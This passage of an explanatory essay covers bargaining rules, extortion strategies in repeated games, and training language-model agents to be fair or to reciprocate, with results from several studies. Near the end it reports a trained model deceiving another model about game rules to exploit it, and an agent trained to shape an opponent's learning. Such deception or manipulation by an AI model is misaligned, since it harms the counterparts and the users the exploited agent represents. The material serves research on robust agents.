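so u is about 0.77. Armstrong's version would give each player 0.8. The penalty therefore costs each of them only about 0.03, while their disagreement about fairness has already cost them 0.2.

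A badly chosen fair set gives no protection. One of Garrabrant's players considers any outcome fair if it cooperates, and its payoff can be anything from 1 down to −1, depending on how the procedure breaks ties. The procedure can also fail when it includes a third party's interests. In a later *Cooperative Oracles* post, he adds a bystander who has no moves and whose payoff is the negative of the players' total payoff. No outcome can then be better for everyone than another, so even mutual defection is an acceptable result.

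### Choosing the fair point

Yudkowsky assumes that the agent has a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. Commenters objected that two agents' utilities have no common scale, and Yudkowsky accepts this. If one agent multiplied all its payoffs by ten, its choices wouldn't change, so the two payoffs in (12, 12) aren't inherently equal.

The refusal rule doesn't need a common scale for the two players' gains. The fraction 5/(10 − s) divides the gain the responder considers fair for the proposer by the gain the proposer is asking for, so changing the proposer's units doesn't affect it. The lack of a common scale affects only the choice of the fair point. Nash's standard, which picks the point where the product of the two gains is largest, doesn't need a common scale either, and it gives (12, 12) in Yudkowsky's game. But there are competing standards, and Anthony DiGiovanni warns in *CLR's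 Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that even advanced AI systems might not agree on one way to divide the gains.

An agent could also pick a greedy fair point. If a responder refuses everything below 9, a proposer who only wants money will offer 9. *Ultimatum Game* recommends that proposers protect themselves with the same kind of rule, by offering such a responder 9 at most 55% of the time. The responder's expected payoff is then less than 5, so she would have done better by asking for half.

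In an ordinary sale, the agent also has to know what the other side gains. Suppose again that a buyer values a good at 100 and the seller's true cost is 40, so the fair price is 70. If the seller admits his cost and asks for 80, he would gain 40 instead of 30, so the buyer accepts just under 75% of the time. If he claims a cost of 60, the price of 80 looks fair and the buyer always accepts. The rule therefore doesn't protect the buyer against false claims of cost. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in to a threat, but a buyer who treated every price as a threat would rarely buy anything.

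### Other buyers and second offers

The formula assumes that a refused proposer gets nothing. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half as many paperclips. This doesn't hurt a buyer who can get the other half next door at the same low price.

If the proposer expects to get v elsewhere after a refusal, and the responder still considers 5 his fair share, she must keep her probability of acceptance below

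(5 − v) / (10 − s − v)

For an offer of 4, the limit falls from 83% when v is 0 to 75% when v is 2 and 50% when v is 4. When v reaches 5, she has to refuse every unfair offer, so the rule no longer helps her reach deals with people who honestly disagree.

Refusing unfair offers at random may not make them unprofitable if the proposer can follow a refusal with a better offer. One of Samin's readers imagined an agent that refuses an unfair offer half the time and afterwards accepts only a fair one. An opponent can open by keeping 9 of 10, offer an equal split if the agent refuses, and get 7 on average. Samin suggests refusing all the early offers and applying the refusal probabilities only to the last. But an agent often can't tell which offer is the last, and in SovereignNegotiation-Bench false claims that an offer was final made models worse at representing their users. Some opponents also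 return with a better offer for honest reasons, such as a deal elsewhere falling through, and a policy strict enough to stop the trick would lose deals with them too.

### Being known and believed

An opponent who doesn't know about the rule can't respond to it. If he offers 3, the responder gets 2.14 on average instead of the 3 she would get by always accepting.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author, the head of a risk team at a financial company, tried publishing the rule. Before a performance review, the team head told the boss the probability of staying after each rating: 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after a formal warning plan. The rating was average, and the team head rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss never saw the roll. The team head had offered to make the draw checkable by sending a hash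 before the review. A hash is a short code computed from a secret number, and anyone can later use it to confirm that the number hasn't changed.

Publishing a refusal policy first may not be enough, because the opponent may have already committed to an offer. One reader imagined an opponent who says he chose his offer before he knew whom he would face. Supporters of the rule reply that the agent should refuse a given offer with the same probability whether or not the opponent has committed to it, so that opponents gain nothing by committing. In a discussion of his agenda, DiGiovanni answers that this deters only opponents who know the policy in advance, and that an opponent who expected a softer policy may already be unable to back down. In the agenda's example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done.

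The opponent must also be able to tell which agent he is facing. *Ultimatum Game* considers a population in which most responders accept an offer of 3 about 70% of the time but some "doves" accept it 90% of the time. Once more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering 3 earns more on average than offering 5, and the others would have to refuse more often to make 5 the better offer. The article suggests that this may be why people refuse low offers more often than the rule requires.

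Many language models accept unfair offers. The open models that Ferraz and colleagues tested accepted a fifth of the pot about 80% of the time, often enough to make that offer more profitable than an equal split. If these models were mixed with responders that always refused it, the refusers would have to make up more than 22% of the population before the offer earned less than an equal split. Below that share, an agent that proposers can't recognise loses money by refusing and doesn't deter them from making unfair offers.

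### Extortion in repeated games

A player can also take an unfair share over many rounds without ever making an offer that looks unfair. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of strategies that do this. They used the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection.

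In one of their examples, the extortioner looks only at the previous round. After mutual cooperation, she cooperates again with probability 11/13. If she cooperated and the other player defected, she cooperates half the time, and if she defected while he cooperated, about 27% of the time. After mutual defection she never cooperates. Press and Dyson prove that over many rounds, whatever the other player does,

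her average − 1 = 3 × (his average − 1)

Her gain over the mutual-defection payoff is therefore three times his. He earns the most by always cooperating, which gives him 1.91 and her 3.73, and a longer memory doesn't help him.

A player that only maximises its own payoff gives in to extortion. Press and Dyson simulated a player that made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its score, and in every run it ended up cooperating fully with an extortioner whose strategy never changed. Training an agent to maximise its payoff works by similar adjustments, so it could teach the agent to do the same.

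Aversion to being behind can protect the target of extortion, as it protects a responder in the ultimatum game. A target who gives in gains 0.91 over mutual defection but ends up 1.82 behind the extortioner, so he prefers mutual defection if his α is above 0.5. An extortioner who demands χ times the target's gain fails if his α exceeds 1/(χ − 1). If his α is 1 and she knows it, she can demand at most twice his gain, and he gets 2.25. If he cared only about money, she could demand a multiple so large that he got barely more than 1.

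Yudkowsky's rule gives a milder defence. If the target gives in fully just under 73% of the time and otherwise defects throughout, the extortioner's average payoff is slightly less than the 3 she could get from mutual cooperation, and the target's is about 1.67.

Tit-for-tat also defends against extortion. It forces the two players' average payoffs to be equal, and the extortioner's formula allows equal payoffs only at 1 each, so she gains nothing. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) finds that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when players take turns.

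All of these defences rely on the extortioner noticing that extortion is unprofitable and changing her strategy. If she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", a target who refuses loses money and gains nothing by refusing.

### Extortion against people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion. They had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate, and others were "generous", meaning they encouraged cooperation but never came out ahead. Against every program, the student would have earned the most by always cooperating.

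The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs. When a student facing the harsher extortionate program cooperated 10% less, the program lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1 cents.

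Hilbe and colleagues attribute this mainly to a concern for fairness, which more than half the participants mentioned afterwards. They also considered whether the students had too little time to learn, but both kinds of program rewarded cooperation about equally, so slow learning should have affected both. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) later reported the opposite result and suggested that the students may have had too little time. The rewards were harder to discover against the extortioners, which opened by defecting and always defected after a student did. A student who began by defecting saw only defection until he tried cooperating, whereas the generous programs opened by cooperating. Slow learning could therefore explain part of the difference.

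Refusal also works less well when the extortioner can switch to another partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, stronger players who could do this earned 27.1 cents if they behaved extortionately and 22.1 cents if they didn't. Their partners earned 16.1 cents with extortioners and 22.1 cents with non-extortioners. An outside reward can also make refusal less effective. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, partners punished extortioners by defecting, but the extortioners, who stood to win a €10 bonus for coming out ahead, didn't become more cooperative. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it could be part of an equilibrium. In the other games, attempts at extortion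 just ended cooperation.

Owners may still want extortionate agents. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports another experiment, in which groups voted for extortionate players to represent them.

### Whether a language model can follow the rule

To follow Yudkowsky's rule, a model has to accept an offer of 4 about 83% of the time, which means choosing at random with that probability. Models' answers do vary between runs, and in the Osaka experiment GPT-5.4 accepted an offer of 30 points 62% of the time. But nobody had chosen that frequency, and it didn't make low offers unprofitable, since the first mover still did best by offering less than 40. An owner who sets a model to always give its most probable answer removes the randomness.

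*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives some idea of how reliably models follow a prescribed bargaining policy. The researchers wanted models to give in to a threat to burn money exactly as often as they gave in to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios and sampled a model's response to each one 20 times to estimate how often it gave in.

Instructions in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, came much closer to the target frequencies. If a model was supposed to give in 2 times out of 10, for instance, the researchers could keep examples in that ratio. Splitting the task into three prompts also came much closer. The first detected the unusual threat, the second rewrote it as an ordinary one, and the third asked for a decision without mentioning the policy.

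These results are encouraging but limited. The target was each model's own habit rather than a chosen number. When the researchers tried to train a model to give one-word answers in fixed proportions, the training service produced invalid results that they couldn't explain. The models were also old (they included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus). Each made only a single decision, so no opponent could argue with a refusal.

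An opponent would have a good argument against refusing an unfair offer that has already arrived, because refusing leaves the agent with less and the benefit comes only from what proposers expect beforehand. A model that considers its owner's interests one offer at a time will find this persuasive. Claude announced that it would abolish discount codes in Anthropic's shop but reversed the decision within days, which is another reason to doubt that a model would keep to the rule in conversation.

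An owner can avoid both problems by leaving the decision to ordinary code. The model reads the offer and passes on the figures. A program calculates the probability of refusal, draws a random number and returns "accept" or "refuse", and the model writes the reply. In Liu's test, a program that blocked unauthorised commitments prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, which suggests that this approach could work. The owner could also publish the program and a hash of the random seed to give opponents reason to trust it.

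Opponents could still try to mislead the model about the figures it passes to the program, such as the seller's cost. They could also change a refused offer slightly to get another random draw. If a proposer offers 4, is refused and then offers 4.01, a program that treats this as a new offer will accept one of the two about 97% of the time. This raises the proposer's expected payoff from just under 5 to about 5.8, so the program has to treat all offers for the same good as a single negotiation.

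## Training models to be fair and to reciprocate

A program that calculates when to refuse can protect an agent only if the deal can be described by a few numbers. Training might instead teach the model to respond to fairness in other kinds of deals too. Researchers have written down a moral preference and trained a model on the choices that follow from that preference. They have also trained models in repeated games until the models learned to reciprocate.

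### A written moral preference

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o. One learned from the choices of a purely selfish player. The other learned from the choices of *homo moralis*, an imaginary player devised by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who also cares about what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. That player's utility is

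U = (1 − κ) · (own expected payoff) + κ · (own payoff if the other player acted alike)

where κ (kappa) is the weight on the moral part.

Take the usual prisoner's dilemma, which pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector while the cooperator gets 0. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, then

- cooperating is worth (1 − κ) · 3q + 3κ
- defecting is worth (1 − κ) · (1 + 4q) + κ

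When κ is 1, the first part of each line disappears, leaving 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Neither value depends on q, so the agent cooperates even with an opponent it knows will defect, and gets 0 while the opponent gets 5. With these payoffs, any κ above one half makes the agent cooperate whatever q is.

Lu and colleagues set κ to one half and used a version of the game in which the second player sees the first player's move. The agent therefore needs a plan for both roles, including how to answer a defection. If both players planned to cooperate first and to return cooperation, nobody would defect, so the moral part of the formula doesn't depend on how the agent would answer a defection. The selfish part favors defecting back, because that has a higher payoff than being the lone cooperator. This *homo moralis* can therefore look like a reciprocator, though it retaliates out of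 self-interest rather than to enforce a norm.

### What the moral agent learned

Lu and colleagues trained each version of GPT-4o on only 400 examples. Every example had different payoffs and included a worked calculation and the resulting choice. The calculations assumed that opponents cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment. The researchers picked most of the examples so that the right answer would differ from the choice an altruistic or inequity-averse player would make.

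They then tested the models 50 times on each of six sets of payoffs in this game, in a trust game and in a simplified ultimatum game. Before training, GPT-4o cooperated on its first move 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and its behaviour changed little when the payoffs changed. Its choices implied a β (aversion to being ahead) of 0.61 and an α (aversion to being behind) of only 0.04, which is the profile of an agent that concedes. Prompting it to be selfish or moral did not make its choices consistently follow either preference.

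After training, the moral agent opened with cooperation 98% of the time. It returned cooperation 89% of the time and cooperated after a defection only 6% of the time. It usually failed to return cooperation under just one set of payoffs, and this is also evidence that it had learned something from the formula. Under those payoffs, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while a lone defector got 90 and the cooperator 10. If the second player always defects after the first cooperates, players who are equally likely to be in either role average 50, so the formula recommends that the second player defect.

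The formula doesn't explain how the trained agents behaved in the ultimatum game. The proposer could split 100 points equally or make one particular unequal offer, and if the responder refused, both players got 10. A selfish responder should accept any offer above 10. So should *homo moralis*, because two players who accept everything average 50 points across the two roles. Yet both trained agents refused low offers more often than GPT-4o had before training.

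| Offer | GPT-4o accepts | Selfish agent accepts | Moral agent accepts | Proposer's average against the moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 43.5 |
| 35 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 49.6 |
| 30 | 100% | 96% | 66% | 49.6 |
| 25 | 100% | 24% | 60% | 49.0 |
| 20 | 96% | 14% | 26% | 28.2 |
| 15 | 54% | 0% | 2% | 11.5 |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates and includes the 10 points that the proposer keeps after a refusal. Against the moral agent, no unequal offer earns the proposer more than the 50 points from an equal split. Against the original GPT-4o, a proposer could average about 77 by offering 20, and against the selfish agent about 68 by offering 30. The moral agent came close to Yudkowsky's rule of refusing unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable, although nobody had trained it to do that. With only 50 trials per offer, the proposer's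 averages could be off by several points, so a slightly unequal offer might still earn more than an equal split.

The moral agent also departed from its formula when it set prices. Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents run competing firms for 300 rounds. Two selfish firms in equilibrium would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, pairs of untrained models charged an average of 1.84, selfish agents 1.73 and moral agents 1.64. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the moral agents charged 1.44.

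Lu and colleagues consider these low prices consistent with the moral preference. But a firm whose rival always matches its price earns the most at the monopoly price, so the moral part of the formula favours higher prices, at the customers' expense. When a moral agent faced a selfish one under the long-run prompt, the moral agent charged 1.68 and the selfish one 1.66. At those prices the selfish firm earns about 7% more, a small advantage based on only a few runs.

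A written preference is easy to inspect, but the trained model may follow it only in situations close to its training. The tests also did not include an opponent that had learned to exploit the moral agent.

### Moral rewards

Researchers can also build a moral principle into the reward for reinforcement learning. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, which they trained on a repeated prisoner's dilemma where a player who defected alone got a payoff of 4.

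One reward was the two players' total payoff, and the model trained on it cooperated almost every time, whatever its opponent had just done. The reward encourages this because cooperating with a defector produces a total of 4, all of it for the defector, while defecting back produces only 2. An agent that maximises the total payoff will therefore accept being exploited whenever the exploiter gains more than the agent loses.

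Another reward subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against a player who had cooperated in the previous round. The trained model almost never did this, and it mostly defected against players who had defected. It behaved much like tit-for-tat, but the reward gave it no incentive to retaliate, since cooperating with a defector and defecting back both scored zero. An owner who wants an agent to defend itself would do better to reward that explicitly.

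What models learn from this training may also not transfer well to other settings. Tennant and colleagues found that models kept their strategies when the two actions had new labels, but not when the meanings of the old labels were swapped. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that training with moral rewards reduced harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%, but only when the model trained on public goods games, in which players pay into a common fund, and not when it trained on reciprocity between pairs.

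Moral language can increase cooperation without training, but it doesn't reliably make a model reciprocate. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated games, described either in neutral terms or as business decisions with an ethical side, such as whether to honour a contract or protect users' privacy. Half the opponents always cooperated and half always defected. The ethical versions raised GPT-4o's cooperation from 20% to 68% and lowered its payoff from 80 to 32, on a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (100).

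Backmann and colleagues also measured how closely each model's moves matched its opponent's previous move. A model that ignored its opponent and always did the same thing would score 50. GPT-4o cooperated more in the ethical versions, but its score fell from 65 to 58, so it responded less to whether its opponent cooperated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score stayed at 76 while its cooperation rose from 34% to 56%. The researchers supplied the ethical description in these tests, but a counterpart who presents a deal as a moral matter might get a similar response.

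### Payoff training in repeated games

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that payoff training produced greed rather than reciprocity in three games of ten rounds each. One might have expected reciprocity because repeated games, unlike the single sales that the surplus-trained buyer practised on, give even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate.

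The first is the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions labelled A and B so that models are less likely to recognise it. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If they ask for more than there is, they share the items in proportion to their claims.

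The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds messages and private information. In each round the players divide ten coins. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Neither can tell from their own hand alone who has won. They send each other one message and then claim coins at the same time, under the same sharing rule. Both hands and claims become public before the next round.

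If both players always claim all ten coins, they get five each. Five coins are worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand always claims none, the other gets all ten, worth 100, and over many rounds both players average 50.

Piche and colleagues trained several models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in pairs, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. All of them became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but claimed every coin. The training method explains this fairly well, because each agent's update treats the other's behaviour as fixed, and against any fixed claim, claiming more gets more coins. Both agents therefore raise their claims, and neither learns that its restraint could lead the other to show restraint too.

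### Advantage Alignment

To teach reciprocity, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that some of them had earlier helped design for small neural networks. It changes how strongly each update encourages or discourages an action. For the agent's action in round t, the weight is

A(t) + β · γ · B(t) · [γ · A(t−1) + γ² · A(t−2) + …]

A positive weight makes the action more likely in future, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The parts are:

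- A(t), the agent's own advantage, is how much more it earned from round t onwards than it typically does in the same situation. Ordinary payoff training uses only this.
- B(t) is the same figure for the other player, so it is positive if things went better than usual for them.
- The bracket adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes recent rounds count for more.
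- β sets the strength of the whole extra term. (It has nothing to do with the β in the inequity-aversion formula.)

The extra term is positive when the agent has been doing well and its action helps the other player, or when the agent has been doing badly and its action hurts the other player. In the other two cases it is negative.

Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the settings for the prisoner's dilemma, and the agent makes a concession that costs it 1 and gives the other player 3. If its advantage in the previous round was +2 and there were no earlier rounds, the bracket is 1.8 and the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 2.43. The total weight is −1 + 2.43 = 1.43, so the agent becomes more likely to make such concessions. If its advantage in the previous round was instead −2, the total weight is −1 − 2.43 = −3.43, so the agent becomes less likely to make them.

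This term follows from the assumption that the other player tends to choose whatever brings it a higher payoff. If an agent is generous after rounds that go well for it and harsh after rounds that go badly, such a player earns more by treating the agent well.

The agent's own results are a rough guide to how the other player has behaved, since a bad round may be bad luck. Piche and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by playing each set of hands several times and comparing an agent's earnings only with its earnings in other games with the same hands. Without this step, agents in Trust-and-Split barely improved. The researchers also had to keep β fairly small, because with a large β an agent can increase the extra term by making its own results worse.

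The agents practised against current and earlier versions of themselves. With β at zero, they became greedy in every run, so varied opponents alone didn't prevent greed. Calculating B(t) requires the other player's rewards, which are available in a training game but not in a real negotiation, where the finished agent doesn't need them.

### Reciprocators against other agents

Piche and colleagues trained eight reciprocators this way from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For comparison, they trained greedy agents on their own payoff and cooperators on the total payoff. The table shows average earnings per round in Trust-and-Split.

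| First agent | Second agent | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocator | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocator | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperators are ideal partners for each other but very easy to exploit. A cooperator that claimed all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing hand would average 25 against a greedy agent. These cooperators averaged only 17.5, so they must have given up coins even when they valued the coins more than their opponent did.

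The reciprocator earns 1.3 less against a greedy agent than another greedy agent would. The greedy agent gets 30.0 against the reciprocator but could have gotten about 37 by cooperating. In one game, a reciprocator responded to a greedy claim by claiming everything itself, then went back to cooperating two rounds later, after its opponent had done the same.

Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games. Prompting was a weak substitute for training here, as it was for fairness in the ultimatum game.

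### An opponent trained to exploit

The greedy agents in the table had not trained against reciprocators, and an opponent that had trained against them might find a weakness. So Piche and colleagues froze an agent and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against it, which is close to measuring exploitability directly.

They began with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small Qwen model began to exploit it, and the gap between their earnings kept widening. For example, the Qwen model said that scissors beat rock, so it must value the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The lie was about a public rule that any model of this size can state correctly, unlike a seller's false claim about costs. GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning was mostly arithmetic and contained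 nothing about whether it was being deceived. The same trick worked on GPT-5 nano in a single run.

The new agent instead learned to cooperate when trained against a frozen reciprocator. This is better evidence of robustness than exists for the surplus-trained buyer, since a seller trained against that buyer took most of the available gain. It still gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The attackers trained for about 12 hours per run against the reciprocators and about 56 against GPT-OSS-120B. Much of the difference may be because the larger model takes longer to run, but a longer attack on the reciprocators might also have found a way to exploit them.

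Greed is also unusually easy to deter in Trust-and-Split. A player with the losing hand who claims all ten coins against a cooperating opponent gets five, worth 5 points. If the opponent retaliates the next time that player has the winning hand, the player gets 50 points instead of 100, a loss ten times the earlier gain. The opponent also earns 5 points by retaliating, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game has to give up money to refuse an unfair offer. Reciprocators might do less well in a game where players gain more from greed and lose a lot by punishing it.

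### Failed runs and other limits

Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents instead of reciprocators, which affects the averages in the table. If those two earned 27.5 against copies of themselves, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to full cooperation. An owner could identify a failed run by having the agent play a copy of itself.

The failed runs may also explain why reciprocators seem to take advantage of cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. If the two greedy agents did as well against cooperators as the payoff-trained ones, which earned 50.6 and left their partners 17.5, the other six would have earned about 43 and their partners about 44, so those six would not have been exploiting cooperators.

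The same correction doesn't remove the problem in Split No-Comm. Reciprocators there earned 134 to the cooperators' 103, or about 131 to 114 without two greedy runs. This follows from the training method, which still rewards an agent for its own gain, so the agent has less reason to hold back against a player who never retaliates. An owner who wants an agent to treat trusting customers well would have to train for that separately.

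Piche and colleagues also tried the method, with the same settings, on Olmo 3 7B, which is from a different model family. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, and the model began to produce malformed text. The method might work with more careful tuning, but so far the evidence for reciprocators comes from one small model in two-player games. Piche and colleagues also give no guarantee about the worst an opponent could do.

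The most serious limit for bargaining is that both hands become public after every round. If a player lies about valuing the coins more, the reciprocator finds out at once and can retaliate in the next round. In an ordinary sale, the buyer may never learn the seller's true cost, so a reciprocator might reward a liar for years or punish an honest seller whose costs have risen.

Repetition might help even without this disclosure. In Trust-and-Split, each player should have the winning hand about half the time, so a player who claims to have it ten times in a row is probably lying. If the hands are independent, an honest player has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a run. A buyer could use the same reasoning only if it knew how often a seller's costs should be high.

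### Other ways to learn reciprocity

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can learn to cooperate without a special update. The Google team trained small sequence models, not language models, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits, such as cooperating 80% of the time after being betrayed. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they had, so they had to work it out during the game.

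Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, while agents that trained only against other learning agents, or that were told whom they were facing, learned to defect.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, which works on an agent that quickly finds the best response to any opponent. To show this, they froze an agent that had trained only against the simple programs and trained a new one against it, much as Piche and colleagues did. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. But when two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

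So adapting well to an opponent can make an agent exploitable. The frozen agent had not yet learned from other learners, so this test doesn't show how well the agents that eventually cooperated would resist extortion.

A related risk is that an opponent could influence what an agent learns after its owner deploys it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained one copy of Gemma 2 2B to influence how another copy learned. The second copy updated after every 20-round game, while the first was rewarded for its total over five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each per round, whereas the trained influencer steered its opponent into behaviour it could exploit. In games where both sides gain from coordinating, the same method improved the joint result. Piche and colleagues tested reciprocating agents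 that were frozen, and an agent that kept learning from its customers might stop reciprocating.

Advantage Alignment needs the other player's rewards during training. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (October 2026) seeks to remove that need by having the agent learn reciprocity from its own reward alone. The paper covers only two-player games, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish.

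With more parties, an agent first has to work out whom to trust. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models played repeated negotiation games in groups that included a hidden adversary, and carried their trust in each other from one game to the next. They identified the adversary within a few games, but did not get the full benefit of this knowledge in the agreements they reached.

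### Which fairness cues reciprocators respond to

The reciprocators in Trust-and-Split respond to both the opponent's past play and which player values the coins more. They claim more from an opponent that has been greedy, and they claim nearly all the coins with a winning hand and nearly none with a losing one.

The reciprocators don't treat an unequal result as unfair. In a perfectly cooperative round, one player gets 100 and the other gets nothing. This evens out only if both players get the winning hand about equally often, which happens on average but not in every match. If each round's hands are drawn independently, one player will get at least seven of the ten winning hands in about a third of matches. With full cooperation, that player earns 700 or more and the other 300 or less. An inequity-averse agent might share some coins to compensate, but the reciprocators' training gives them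 no particular reason to.

The games also contain no claims of hardship, customers who ask for the same discount as a colleague, or arguments about which standard of fairness applies. A reciprocator's resistance to a greedy opponent in Trust-and-Split is therefore little evidence of how it would handle a customer who pleads poverty.

The moral agent that Lu and colleagues trained has a different weakness. Its formula evaluates a plan by what would happen if both players followed it, which is a reasonable test of fairness when they are equally likely to be in either role. But a shop and its customers never swap roles, so the shop's agent could rate a plan as fair on the assumption that the two sides take turns at an advantage, when the advantage always goes to the shop.

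Fixed roles are also a problem for agents that reciprocate. When a buyer and a seller meet repeatedly, neither can make up for a bad deal by being the one who values the coins more next time, so they have to agree on which price counts as cooperative. If the buyer's agent has learned to treat 70 as the cooperative price and the seller's agent has learned 80, each may mistake the other's honest offers for greed and retaliate, as one of Stastny and colleagues' agents did when it punished an opponent for holding a different standard of fairness.
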